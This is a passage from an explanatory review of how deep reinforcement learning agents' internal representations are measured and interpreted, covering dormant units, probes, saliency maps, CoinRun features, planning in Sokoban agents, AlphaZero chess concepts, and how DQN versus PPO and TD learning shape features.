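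The theory behind the measure concerns the steepest slope, but Wang and colleagues chose the average slope, partly because it correlated better with transfer performance. A correlation between complexity reduction and transfer is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than if they had fixed the definition beforehand.

Dynamics awareness measures whether states that follow one another have similar features:

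dynamics awareness = (distance to a random state − distance to the next state) / distance to a random state

Both distances are averages over the sample. If the next state is 1 unit away and a random state is 4 units away, the score is 0.75. Proto-value functions would score well because they vary smoothly along the paths an agent can take.

Diversity measures whether the features distinguish states that have the same value. Two cells on opposite sides of the goal, each five steps away, have equal values. An encoder that has specialised in the current task could give them identical features, which would be useless if the goal moved next to one of them. For each pair of states, let v be the difference in value and f the distance between features, each as a fraction of its maximum in the sample. Then

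diversity = 1 − average of min(v / (f + 0.01), 1)

A pair with a value difference of v = 0.1 and a feature distance of f = 0.8 contributes 0.12 to the average, and a pair with the same v but f = 0.1 contributes 0.91. The first pair raises diversity because it is far apart in feature space despite having similar values.

Measuring the sixth property, non-interference, requires data from training as well as a snapshot of the features, because it depends on how updates change TD errors in other states. A higher score on any of the six properties doesn't necessarily mean a better representation. For example, the representations that transferred best in the maze had moderate orthogonality and sparsity.

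### Dead and dormant units

A dead unit outputs zero for every input, although in practice researchers can only check the inputs they sampled. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to units that are merely very quiet. They give each unit a score:

score = average |output| of the unit / average |output| of all units in its layer

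A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. With ReLU and τ = 0, the dormant units are the dead units. Sokar and colleagues used τ = 0 for their first analyses and 0.025 or 0.1 when they tested a method for resetting dormant units.

Other papers use different thresholds, so a percentage of dormant units is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) counts a unit as dormant if its output is below a fixed number such as 0.00001, regardless of the rest of the layer. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls a unit active if its average output exceeds 0.01. A unit with an average output of 0.001 in a layer where the average is 0.02 has a score of 0.05, so it is dormant at τ = 0.1 but not at τ = 0.025. It is not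 dormant by the fixed threshold of 0.00001, but it is inactive by Norton's.

A unit with a low average can still be useful. For example, a tile covering a corner that the agent rarely visits would have a low average, but it stores everything the agent has learned about that corner.

The score can also make the opposite error and count a unit as active when it can barely learn. A tanh unit, whose output lies between −1 and 1, can get stuck near either end, where its gradient almost vanishes. Its output is still large, so it never counts as dormant. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, describe further problems in modern networks, where normalisation layers rescale outputs and parallel branches merge before anyone measures them. They replace the output in Sokar and colleagues' score with the size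 of the gradient that reaches the unit. In a simulated walking task, choosing which units to reset by their output missed many that had stopped receiving useful gradients and selected others that were still learning well. On simple ReLU networks, the two scores worked about equally well.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis, a method machine learning borrowed from neuroscience, tests whether a network represents particular kinds of states similarly. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) apply it to agents in a maze with many symmetries. They record the network's features for every state, centre them and compute the cosine similarity of every pair. They then average the similarities over the pairs of interest, such as states that share the same best action. Because this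 average is meaningful only relative to a baseline, they compare it with the average over all pairs and with the same network before training.

Centring also changes these numbers. In the tile code, cells A and C have a cosine similarity of 0 before centring and −0.8 after. The analysis shows which states are relatively alike, but it cannot show how far an update will spread.

Two networks can also appear very similar even though they were trained on different tasks. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network that learned to report an easy and a hard property of its input without error on new data. The easy property accounted for more than half of the variation in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5 percent. In a similarity analysis, networks trained on both properties looked much like networks trained on the easy one alone. Any method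 that treats variation as a measure of importance, including the participation ratio, can also miss the hard property.

### Linear probes: information present and information used

A linear probe tests whether the features contain one specific piece of information, such as a ball's horizontal position. The researcher records the features in many states, labels each state with the correct value, and trains a linear model to predict the label from the features. If the model predicts well in states it was not trained on, the features contain the information in a form a linear model can use. If it predicts poorly, the information may be missing, or it may be in a form a linear model can't use.

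Some of the success may be due to the probe rather than the representation. Wang and colleagues' maze has 173 possible states, and their largest representations have 640 features. If the 173 feature vectors are linearly independent, a linear probe can fit any labels on them, including random ones. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), a paper on language models, proposes training the same probe on random labels and measuring how much better it does on the real ones. Probing an untrained network is another useful check, because random features preserve much of the input.

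Even a sound probe shows only that information is present, not that the agent uses it. Suppose one feature records whether the ball is moving left, but the heads give that feature a weight of zero. A probe for this information will be perfectly accurate, but the agent would act the same if the feature were wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that such information can be left over from earlier processing. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this with language models trained on control datasets in which a linguistic property did not help with the task. Probes detected the property about as well in these models as in models trained on the original data.

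To show that an agent uses information, a researcher has to change that information and observe the effect on behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues adopt a standard with two parts: the information must be readable from the activity, and altering that activity must change behaviour in the expected way. Ablation is a cruder test that sets chosen units to zero. In one of Norton's Pong agents, only 5 of the 64 units in a layer were active. Setting those five to zero lowered the average score from 14.1 to −21, the worst possible. This shows that the agent needed the five units, but it doesn't show what they represented.

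### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels that most affect a network's output. Researchers make one by computing gradients, or by blurring or covering parts of the image and measuring how the output changes. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used such maps. Forty of the claims went beyond which pixels mattered and proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

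Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations based on saliency maps by changing the game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the map was bright around a gap in the wall. When they shifted or mirrored the bricks, the bright area did not move with the gap, which it should have done if the agent had learned to aim for gaps.

Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of the screen that influence an agent's choices. In maps of an agent playing Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, randomised it or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts, but the score's brightness varied over time in almost the same way in each case. The agent therefore depended on the score display, but the maps gave almost no indication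 of how. Atrey and colleagues also found no meaningful relationship between an enemy's brightness and its distance from the player, although nearby enemies had seemed brighter to people watching the game.

These tests covered one type of agent in two games, so they don't show how often such explanations fail. The maps may also have correctly shown which pixels affected the output. The errors arose when people turned that into a claim about gaps or enemies, which only an experiment on the game could check.

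## What do trained agents represent about their world?

Gradient descent changes an agent's features only to improve its value estimates, its actions or a side task, so a feature need not correspond to anything a person could name. Researchers have found some that do, including features for coins and enemies, for king safety in chess, and for moves the agent will make dozens of steps later.

The evidence for these findings varies in strength. A picture shows which states or patches of the screen are associated with a feature, but a person has to guess what they have in common. A linear probe can show that information is present in the agent's representation, but testing whether the agent uses it requires an intervention.

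### Early maps and probes

The earliest evidence from DQN is a map of the features in its last hidden layer, recorded while the agent played Space Invaders. Mnih and colleagues made the map in *Human-Level Control Through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) with t-SNE, a method that tends to place points with similar features close together in two dimensions. Screens that looked alike ended up near each other, and so did some screens that looked different but had similar expected rewards. Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor drew such maps for three Atari games in *Graying the Black Box* (2016) and found clusters that matched stages of play, such as digging a tunnel through the bricks in Breakout. *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (2024) continues this work in Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. It groups states in which the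 agent behaves similarly in comparable surroundings, such as when it jumps to a higher platform.

Anand, Racah and colleagues used probes instead of pictures in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019). They read the true positions of players, enemies and balls from the game console's memory in 22 games and trained linear probes to predict these positions from the encoders' outputs. They mainly compared encoders trained without reward, so their results provide little evidence about how reward affects what an agent represents.

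### Objects in CoinRun

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) went as far as using interventions to study a PPO agent they trained on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the player dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end. The network has five convolutional layers and no memory, and it receives one 64×64-pixel image at a time. Because the coin is the only reward, the value estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level.

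To find out what this estimate depends on, Hilton and colleagues divided it among the activations of the third convolutional layer. Write a for the layer's activations and F(a) for the value that the rest of the network computes from them. Then

attribution of aᵢ = aᵢ × average of ∂F/∂aᵢ on the straight path from 0 to a

The attributions add up to F(a) − F(0). For a linear value head, they would be the terms of w·φ(s), each feature times its weight. Hilton and colleagues then combined the layer's 32 channels into fewer directions and looked at the screen patches that activated each direction most. Many of the directions were easy to name: coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, the ends of platforms, and the edges of boxes.

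The evidence from these patches consists of pictures, and the attributions also need careful interpretation. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If seeing the end should raise the value by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Walls would appear to lower the value in the second case, although the two networks would behave almost identically.

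The named features explained some odd value estimates. In one frame, the estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent because the network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as if it were a coin. In another, it fell from 94 to 85 percent, mainly because the agent's grey-blue character, crouching against a mottled background, resembled a buzzsaw.

For the intervention, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights of the next layer so that it could no longer receive the buzzsaw direction, and left everything else alone. They tested the result on 10,000 levels:

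| Agent | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving-enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The edits had the effects expected from the labels. The rise in failures at right-moving enemies in the last row isn't necessarily an error, since enemies can turn around. But the buzzsaw label is incomplete. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed at them in 32.20 percent of levels. Removing the direction produced only about 39 percent of that effect, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Repeated edits produced at most about half of the effect before they damaged other abilities.

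### Do readable features require varied training?

Nearly all the readable features were in the third layer. Earlier layers seemed to contain memorised colour patterns, and later ones mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher. Hilton and colleagues noticed that CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects but has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules. This led them to the diversity hypothesis, which is that a network will usually develop interpretable features for objects if and only if its training levels vary enough in how objects are arranged. The same should hold for visual patterns and the rules of the game. They propose that an agent can memorise the levels if there are only a few, but needs features that also work in unseen levels if it trains on many.

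They tested this by training agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two agents for each number of levels. Two researchers then judged eight features of each agent by whether the features responded consistently to the same objects and affected the value in a sensible way. The table averages the published results over agents and researchers.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
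|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every agent completed more than 99 percent of its training levels, so the agents differed in how they performed on new ones. The value estimate of an agent trained on 100 levels rose smoothly, which suggests that the agent had memorised how many steps remained. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

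The overall trend supports the hypothesis, but the judgements are noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5 percent of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75 percent interpretable. The researchers could also partly guess the number of training levels from the smoothness of the value curves, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, performance on new levels improved by 11 points but interpretability did not improve. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

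Another experiment by Hilton and colleagues fits poorly with the idea that visual variety is enough to produce readable features. They tried to generate images that would strongly activate a chosen unit, which works well for networks trained on photographs. For CoinRun, this produced clouds of colour, and the images stayed just as unreadable after the agent was retrained with randomly generated artwork. Hilton and colleagues suggest that variety has to matter for the task. An agent that can finish CoinRun by spotting a few telltale pixels doesn't need richer visual features, however varied the artwork.

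Later evidence is indirect, and no one seems to have repeated the level-count experiment in other games. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues studied models that control robots from images and instructions. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero, that are often easier to name. The team found that fine-tuning on small datasets strengthened features for memorised episodes, while larger datasets promoted general ones. The diversity hypothesis predicts this, although larger datasets aren't always more varied.

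Results from Ms. Pac-Man, whose mazes are the same in every game, complicate the "only if" half. DuPlessie (2025), in *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on small DQN agents for this game and found some features with a clear meaning. One was active in a particular kind of situation and pushed the agent toward some directions over others. The ghosts and remaining pellets still create many different positions, so the training data may have been diverse in the way that mattered.

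DuPlessie's autoencoders also contained many features that never activated. Among the 24 agents studied, the best agents' autoencoders consistently had about 400 to 550 features that did activate. In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness* (2026), DuPlessie suggests that the task may need about this many features. But the layer under study had 512 units, so the count could instead reflect the size of the network.

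### Plans in Sokoban

Finding a plan inside an agent requires a different kind of label from finding coins or buzzsaws, because a plan isn't visible on the screen. Most research on plans uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Guez and colleagues showed in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) that an agent called DRC plays Sokoban very well, and even better with extra time to compute. DRC is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no model for predicting the effects of its actions. Its memory is laid out like the board, with each of its three recurrent layers storing 32 numbers for every square. The agent updates all three layers three times before each move, and each of these updates is called a tick.

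Extra thinking time could help an agent for reasons other than planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use a stricter test for planning, in which the agent must form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on the result.

Bush and colleagues first used probes to predict what the agent would do at each square. One probe predicted whether the agent would step onto the square later in the episode and, if so, from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. The correct answers came from complete episodes. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square and had 160 weights, too few to work out a route by itself. On most squares the right answer is "never", so a probe that always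 gave that answer would have high accuracy. They therefore scored the probes by macro F1, which weights all five possible answers equally. The probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to their input barely helped, so the agent stores what it will do at each square in the part of its memory for that square.

Decoding the whole board shows connected arrows leading from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, the arrows grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes a longer route that works replaces one that leads nowhere. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded plans became better predictions of the agent's later behavior.

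The interventions used levels with a short route and a long one. Each probe has a vector of 32 weights for every answer. Bush and colleagues added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the relevant direction to the square where the long route began. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added vectors of similar length from untrained probes.

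| Layer changed | Agent's route: trained / random | Box's route: trained / random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

The controls are weaker evidence than their average success rates suggest. For the agent's route, those rates had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some random vectors worked quite often. Perhaps any strong disturbance along the short route can push the agent onto the other one. The trained vectors worked much more consistently, with a standard deviation of at most 2.4 points, and they changed the decoded plan in the expected way.

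Across checkpoints from the first 50 million steps of training, the more accurately probes could read the agent's plans, the more additional levels the agent solved when given five steps of thinking. This is a correlation, but the plans probably have something to do with the benefit.

### How the agent stores, extends and revises a plan

Bush and colleagues inferred the search process mostly from pictures of changing plans. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for it in the weights of another DRC agent. They did not need probes, because many of the agent's channels (the 32 numbers that a layer stores for each square) have a meaning on their own. In a "box right" channel, a high value at a square means that a box there will move right.

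Taufeeque and colleagues labelled 75 of the 96 channels in the three layers. They call 59 of these "path channels" because the channels hold the future routes of boxes or of the agent. Some cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover 10 to 50 steps ahead. Having both lets the agent plan two moves on the same square. If one box will cross a square to the right and another will later cross it downwards, a long-term channel holds the later move until the earlier one is over.

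In a simplified example of how the plan grows, a box stands in column 2 of a corridor and its target is in column 7. The agent must push the box right from columns 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

1. The encoder activates "box right" at column 2, next to the box, and at column 6, next to the target.
2. Weights that Taufeeque and colleagues call plan-extension kernels copy the activation one square along, forwards to column 3 and backwards to column 5.
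3. The next update fills column 4 from both sides, and the route is complete.
4. Negative signals at the target keep the activation from spreading past it.

Other kernels pass activation from one direction to another, for example from "box down" to "box right", so that a route can turn a corner. These kernels have smaller weights, which makes the agent extend a route in a straight line where it can.

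The agent still has to turn the box's route into its own moves. To push a box down, it has to step down from the square above, so the "agent down" channel copies "box down", shifted up by one square. Four more channels pick out the next move at the agent's current position, and another four spread that move across the board, where the final layers use it. After each move, the new observation cancels the part of the plan that the agent has just carried out.

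The same kernels let the agent revise a plan. When a route runs into a wall, the wall's square gets a negative value in the path channel, and the kernels pass this value back along the route. The failed part then fades, and another route can grow. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues made such negative values positive in transitions from 512 levels. The change stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1 percent of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9 percent for short-term ones. They note that negative values also have other functions in short-term channels, such as settling conflicts between directions.

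When a box has two workable routes, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, the activation for one route normally faded within two steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues deleted the weights connecting the channels for the two directions, both routes stayed active.

They also checked the labels on a larger scale. Erasing what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, compared with 41.3 percent for a random 37 of the path channels. In another test, they edited channels to change the action the agent was about to take. Editing the box channels worked 86.3 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent for vectors from probes. For the agent's own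 movements, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 percent. The probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, an example of information that is present but that the agent doesn't use.

The agent favours whichever route connects first and most strongly. In normal play this is usually the shortest route, but the agent does not compare lengths exactly, even though the reward function subtracts 0.1 for every step. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues started two routes by hand, one of 13 moves and one of 7, and left each two squares short of completion. The agent chose the 13-move route. When they left that route three squares short instead, the agent chose the 7-move route.

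The mechanism also explained why the agent failed in zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15, where activations faded before the route was complete. Multiplying the weights that update the recurrent memory by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 by 25 without further training. Larger multipliers could make the plan get stuck on a wrong path.

Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and plan-extension kernels in four more agents trained from different random starting weights, so the result isn't specific to one network. But all five agents have the same design, with a memory that matches the board square by square, which may make their plans unusually easy to read. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but no one has shown that agents plan in general. Even in Sokoban, the account doesn't explain how the agent decides when to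 switch between boxes, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes its plan for no apparent reason.

Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban agent trained on 900,000 levels, and most of its channels were interpretable, as the diversity hypothesis predicts. A proper test would compare this agent with agents trained on a few hundred levels.

AI agents have since recovered part of the planning result. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it formed internal plans, without showing them the 2025 paper. Over three runs, the team recovered an average of 8.33 of the paper's 11 main findings. It did best on the probing results and did not find the search from both ends. The paper might have been in the training data of the team's language models, as it had been public for more than a year.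 But recall is unlikely to explain the whole result, since other research systems built on the same models recovered only 6 to 19 percent of the findings, compared with 76 percent here.

This partially replicates the paper's findings but does not extend them. The AI agents also made 24 research proposals that did not overlap with those findings, but one of the paper's authors rated three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5 because they focused on minor details. The two studies also aren't fully independent, because Chung worked on both.

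### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

In Sokoban, researchers could derive labels from the agent's later moves. Chess has a large vocabulary of concepts that people built up over centuries. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues asked whether AlphaZero, which learned purely by playing against itself, had arrived at the same concepts. They trained linear probes at different layers and stages of training, and took many of the labels from Stockfish, a conventional chess program. Many human concepts became readable as training went on. Material, the total worth of each side's pieces, predicted AlphaZero's value estimates early, while mobility and king safety became important later.

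This evidence comes from probes and correlations, and its strength also depends on the concept. Material is a weighted count of pieces, so a linear probe could compute it from the board itself, whereas king safety depends on the relative positions of many pieces.

Later, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that people did not already have. They showed example positions to four leading grandmasters, who then got better at solving positions of the same kind. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for planning in Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero. A probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy in selected positions, and interventions showed that activations on the squares of future moves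 were unusually important to the network's choice. These results cover particular mechanisms, and no one has yet described a chess network's complete algorithm in as much detail as researchers have for Sokoban.

### How these features differ from a tile or a Fourier term

A tile also has a meaning, which is exactly that the state lies in a certain region. Its value, like that of a Fourier term, depends only on the current state. The "box right" feature for a square depends on walls and boxes elsewhere on the board and on what the agent will do later, so it can change when the policy changes. It also depends on how long the agent has been computing, so the same board can produce different feature vectors after the first and fifteenth ticks.

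Even after training, the overlap between two states' features can differ from the similarity of their observations. In a box-pushing puzzle, adding a single wall can change a box's route and, with it, the features in many squares. A local basis built on the raw board would tend to treat the two boards as nearly the same state, although they call for different moves. In CoinRun, the coin feature responds to coins in many different levels, so later layers can reuse it even when the levels' raw pixels have little in common.

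The meaning of a learned feature is only approximate. For example, the direction that detects coins in CoinRun also responds to a white square in the corner of the screen that indicates the agent's speed. A designer can work out every state that activates a hand-designed tile, but the label on a learned feature is reliable only for the kinds of input someone has tested it on.

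## How does the learning objective shape the features?

Two agents can solve the same maze equally well and still represent its cells differently, because their training algorithms have different objectives. Halvagal and colleagues trained one network with DQN and another with PPO. The networks were identical apart from their output heads, and both learned to reach the goal reliably. DQN gave similar features to cells that are symmetric with respect to the goal, while PPO gave similar features to cells with the same best action.

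### Symmetric states and states with the same best action

Halvagal and colleagues explain this kind of symmetry with a grid of two by two cells and a goal in the top right corner. Fold the grid along the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right, and the bottom-right cell lands on the top-left cell. If you also swap up with right and down with left, every move still has the same effect. Going up from the bottom right reaches the goal, and so does going right from the top left. In general, let g be the swap of states and h the swap of actions. The problem is symmetric if, for all states and actions,

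P(s, a, s′) = P(g(s), h(a), g(s′)) and r(s, a) = r(g(s), h(a))

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and r(s, a) is the reward.

An agent can then treat the two swapped cells as one state without losing anything. Researchers call the map from the full problem to the smaller one an MDP homomorphism. MDP stands for Markov decision process, a problem made up of states, actions, transitions and rewards. In the small grid, the map cuts the table of action values from 16 entries to 8.

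Symmetric states can have different best actions. The best move is up in the bottom-right cell and right in the top-left one. Conversely, up is a best move in both bottom cells, although one is one step from the goal and the other is two.

### What DQN and PPO learned in the labyrinth

The main experiment used a gridworld copy of a labyrinth used in mouse research, where the agent must choose correctly at six forks. Halvagal and colleagues gave the networks a view of the maze from above, then compared the trained features of every pair of cells by cosine similarity. In the DQN network, symmetric cells had much more similar features than the average pair, while cells with the same best action had features barely more similar than average. The PPO network showed the opposite pattern. Its encoder also fed a value head, but the policy seems to have dominated the training, and PPO's value estimates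 were less accurate than DQN's.

Grouping cells by symmetry overlaps very little with grouping them by best action. Of all pairs of cells, 2.4 percent are symmetric and 30 percent share a best action. Because 62 percent of the symmetric pairs also share a best action, a network that groups symmetric cells will appear to group cells by action to some extent. But only 5 percent of the same-action pairs are symmetric, so the overlap can't explain PPO's result.

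It is less clear that DQN learned the symmetry itself. Symmetric cells always have the same optimal value, and Halvagal and colleagues note that the structure of the values coincides with the symmetry in this maze. A network that had learned only each cell's distance from the goal could produce much the same similarities.

DQN and PPO also differ in their training data, since only DQN reuses old experience. As a control, Halvagal and colleagues trained Deep SARSA, which learns action values like DQN but from current experience like PPO. Its features grouped symmetric cells as DQN's did, which suggests that the objective matters more here than the source of the data. They ran this comparison in a smaller maze with four forks and random starting cells, and Deep SARSA needed extra rewards for moving closer to the goal.

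The results were weaker outside the maze. All the symmetries are hard to work out in Pong and in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, so Halvagal and colleagues compared states with their mirror images. Only DQN gave mirrored states more similar features than random pairs of states, and in Pong the difference was slight. PPO grouped Pong states by action only in its last layers. In CartPole, both algorithms grouped states by action, so they did not split as clearly as in the maze.

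Saliency maps provide some independent evidence that the algorithm matters. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency of the pixels in each on-screen object, such as the ball or a paddle, for two policy-gradient and two value-based methods in four Atari games. They found that each algorithm had a different pattern of saliency across the objects, and repeated their key results with other kinds of saliency map. The results show that the agents rely on different parts of the screen, but not whether they treat symmetric states alike.

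### Transfer between games, and a language model

Halvagal and colleagues expected that features that respect symmetry would be more useful in a new game that also has a symmetry. They trained agents on one Atari game for 10 million steps, then replaced the output head and continued training on another game. The table compares the final scores of these pretrained agents with those of agents trained only on the new game, with three runs per condition.

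| Pretrained on | New game | DQN: without → with pretraining | PPO: without → with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Breakout | 4.15 → 4.90 | 5.13 → 4.73 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 4.15 → 5.45 | 5.13 → 5.06 |
| Breakout | Pong | 11.78 → 12.69 | 2.12 → −1.67 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | 11.78 → 5.89 | 2.12 → −2.05 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 19.27 → 19.29 | 15.72 → 15.17 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | 19.27 → 20.17 | 15.72 → 16.82 |

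Pretraining raised DQN's average score in five of the six cases and PPO's in one. But several of DQN's gains are smaller than the variation between runs, and its one loss is larger than any of its gains. Halvagal and colleagues point out that Space Invaders is symmetric from left to right and Pong from top to bottom, which might explain this loss. But Breakout is also symmetric from left to right, and pretraining on it did not hurt DQN in Pong. The benefit disappeared when pretraining lasted 200 million steps instead of 10 million.

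Halvagal and colleagues describe the link between symmetry and transfer as a correlation. DQN and PPO differ in many ways, any of which could affect transfer. A causal test would be to train PPO with an added objective that makes its representations of symmetric states similar, and check whether it transfers better.

They also looked for both groupings in a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, without training it on the maze. They described a maze of 15 junctions in six text formats and prompted the model to navigate to a goal. Junctions with the same best action had similar activations in every format. Symmetric junctions had more similar activations than other junctions at the same depth only if the prompt drew the maze as a tree or, to a lesser extent, listed its connections in order. The model's weights didn't change, so these differences between formats came from the prompt.

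### The successor representation

Halvagal and colleagues have no formal theory to predict which symmetries an algorithm will produce. For value-based methods, however, there is a theory of which features TD learning favours. It builds on the successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. Dayan argued that two states should count as close if the agent's future paths from them are similar (*A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments*, 2019).

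The successor representation describes a state by the discounted number of visits the agent will make to each state, including the current visit. Suppose an agent cycles from A to B to C and back to A, with a discount factor of 0.5. Starting from A, it visits A at step 0 and every three steps after that, so the discounted count for A is 1 + 0.125 + 0.016 + … ≈ 1.14.

| Start | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
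|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.14 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.29 | 1.14 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.57 | 0.29 | 1.14 |

If the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it is in C, the last column gives the values of the three states. If the reward moves to A, the values are in the first column, and the agent doesn't have to learn anything else. In matrix form,

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹ and V = MR

where P holds the transition probabilities under the agent's policy and R the rewards. An agent can learn M by TD learning, with visits in place of rewards. But M changes whenever the policy does, so moving the reward is only this easy if the policy stays the same.

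M has one entry for every pair of states, which is far too many for a video game. Successor features, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, replace the visit counts with discounted sums of a shorter list of features:

ψ(s) = expected value of φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …, starting from s₀ = s

If the reward in each state is φ(s)·w, the value is ψ(s)·w. A new reward again requires only new weights, provided that φ can express it.

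Multiplying an eigenvector of P by M only rescales it, so M and P have the same eigenvectors. When an agent moves at random in a world where every step is as likely as its reverse, these eigenvectors are the proto-value functions.

### Which features TD learning favours

An agent that learns by TD picks up some of this structure even if it never receives a reward. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, derived this first for a table of values with very small, averaged updates. They split the error in the values into parts, one for each eigenvector of P. With TD learning, the part with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−(1−γλ)t), where t is training time. With Monte Carlo learning, which uses complete returns as its targets, every part shrinks in proportion to e^(−t). For γ = 0.99, the following shares of the error remain at t = 5:

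| Eigenvalue λ | TD | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 58% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Eventually, the remaining TD error consists almost entirely of the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which are the smooth ones. The value estimates therefore contain information about how states are connected. Monte Carlo estimates move in a straight line to the correct values without gaining this information.

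This result is about value estimates, and it doesn't automatically carry over to features. In a world without rewards, a network with one value head can predict zero everywhere just by shrinking the head's weights, after which its features stop changing. Lyle and Rowland therefore analyse a network with many heads that all predict the same values. They prove that its K features come to span the same space as the top K eigenvectors of P, but only if:

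- there are infinitely many heads, whose random weights never change
- each state's features can change independently of every other state's
- there is no reward, and P has real eigenvalues of different sizes

The features also shrink towards zero in this case, which could cause problems in games with rare rewards. Lyle and Rowland studied a remedy in which each head predicts the value of a different, randomly generated reward. The features then stay away from zero and depend on the singular vectors of M, which may differ from the eigenvectors. In Atari tests, these extra predictions generally helped in games with sparse rewards, including Montezuma's Revenge.

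The assumption of fixed head weights matters a lot. When Lyle and Rowland trained the weights in a simulated maze of four rooms, one feature at first resembled a smooth eigenvector. By the end it resembled the most jagged one, which has the most negative eigenvalue and which a designer of proto-value functions would have discarded first.

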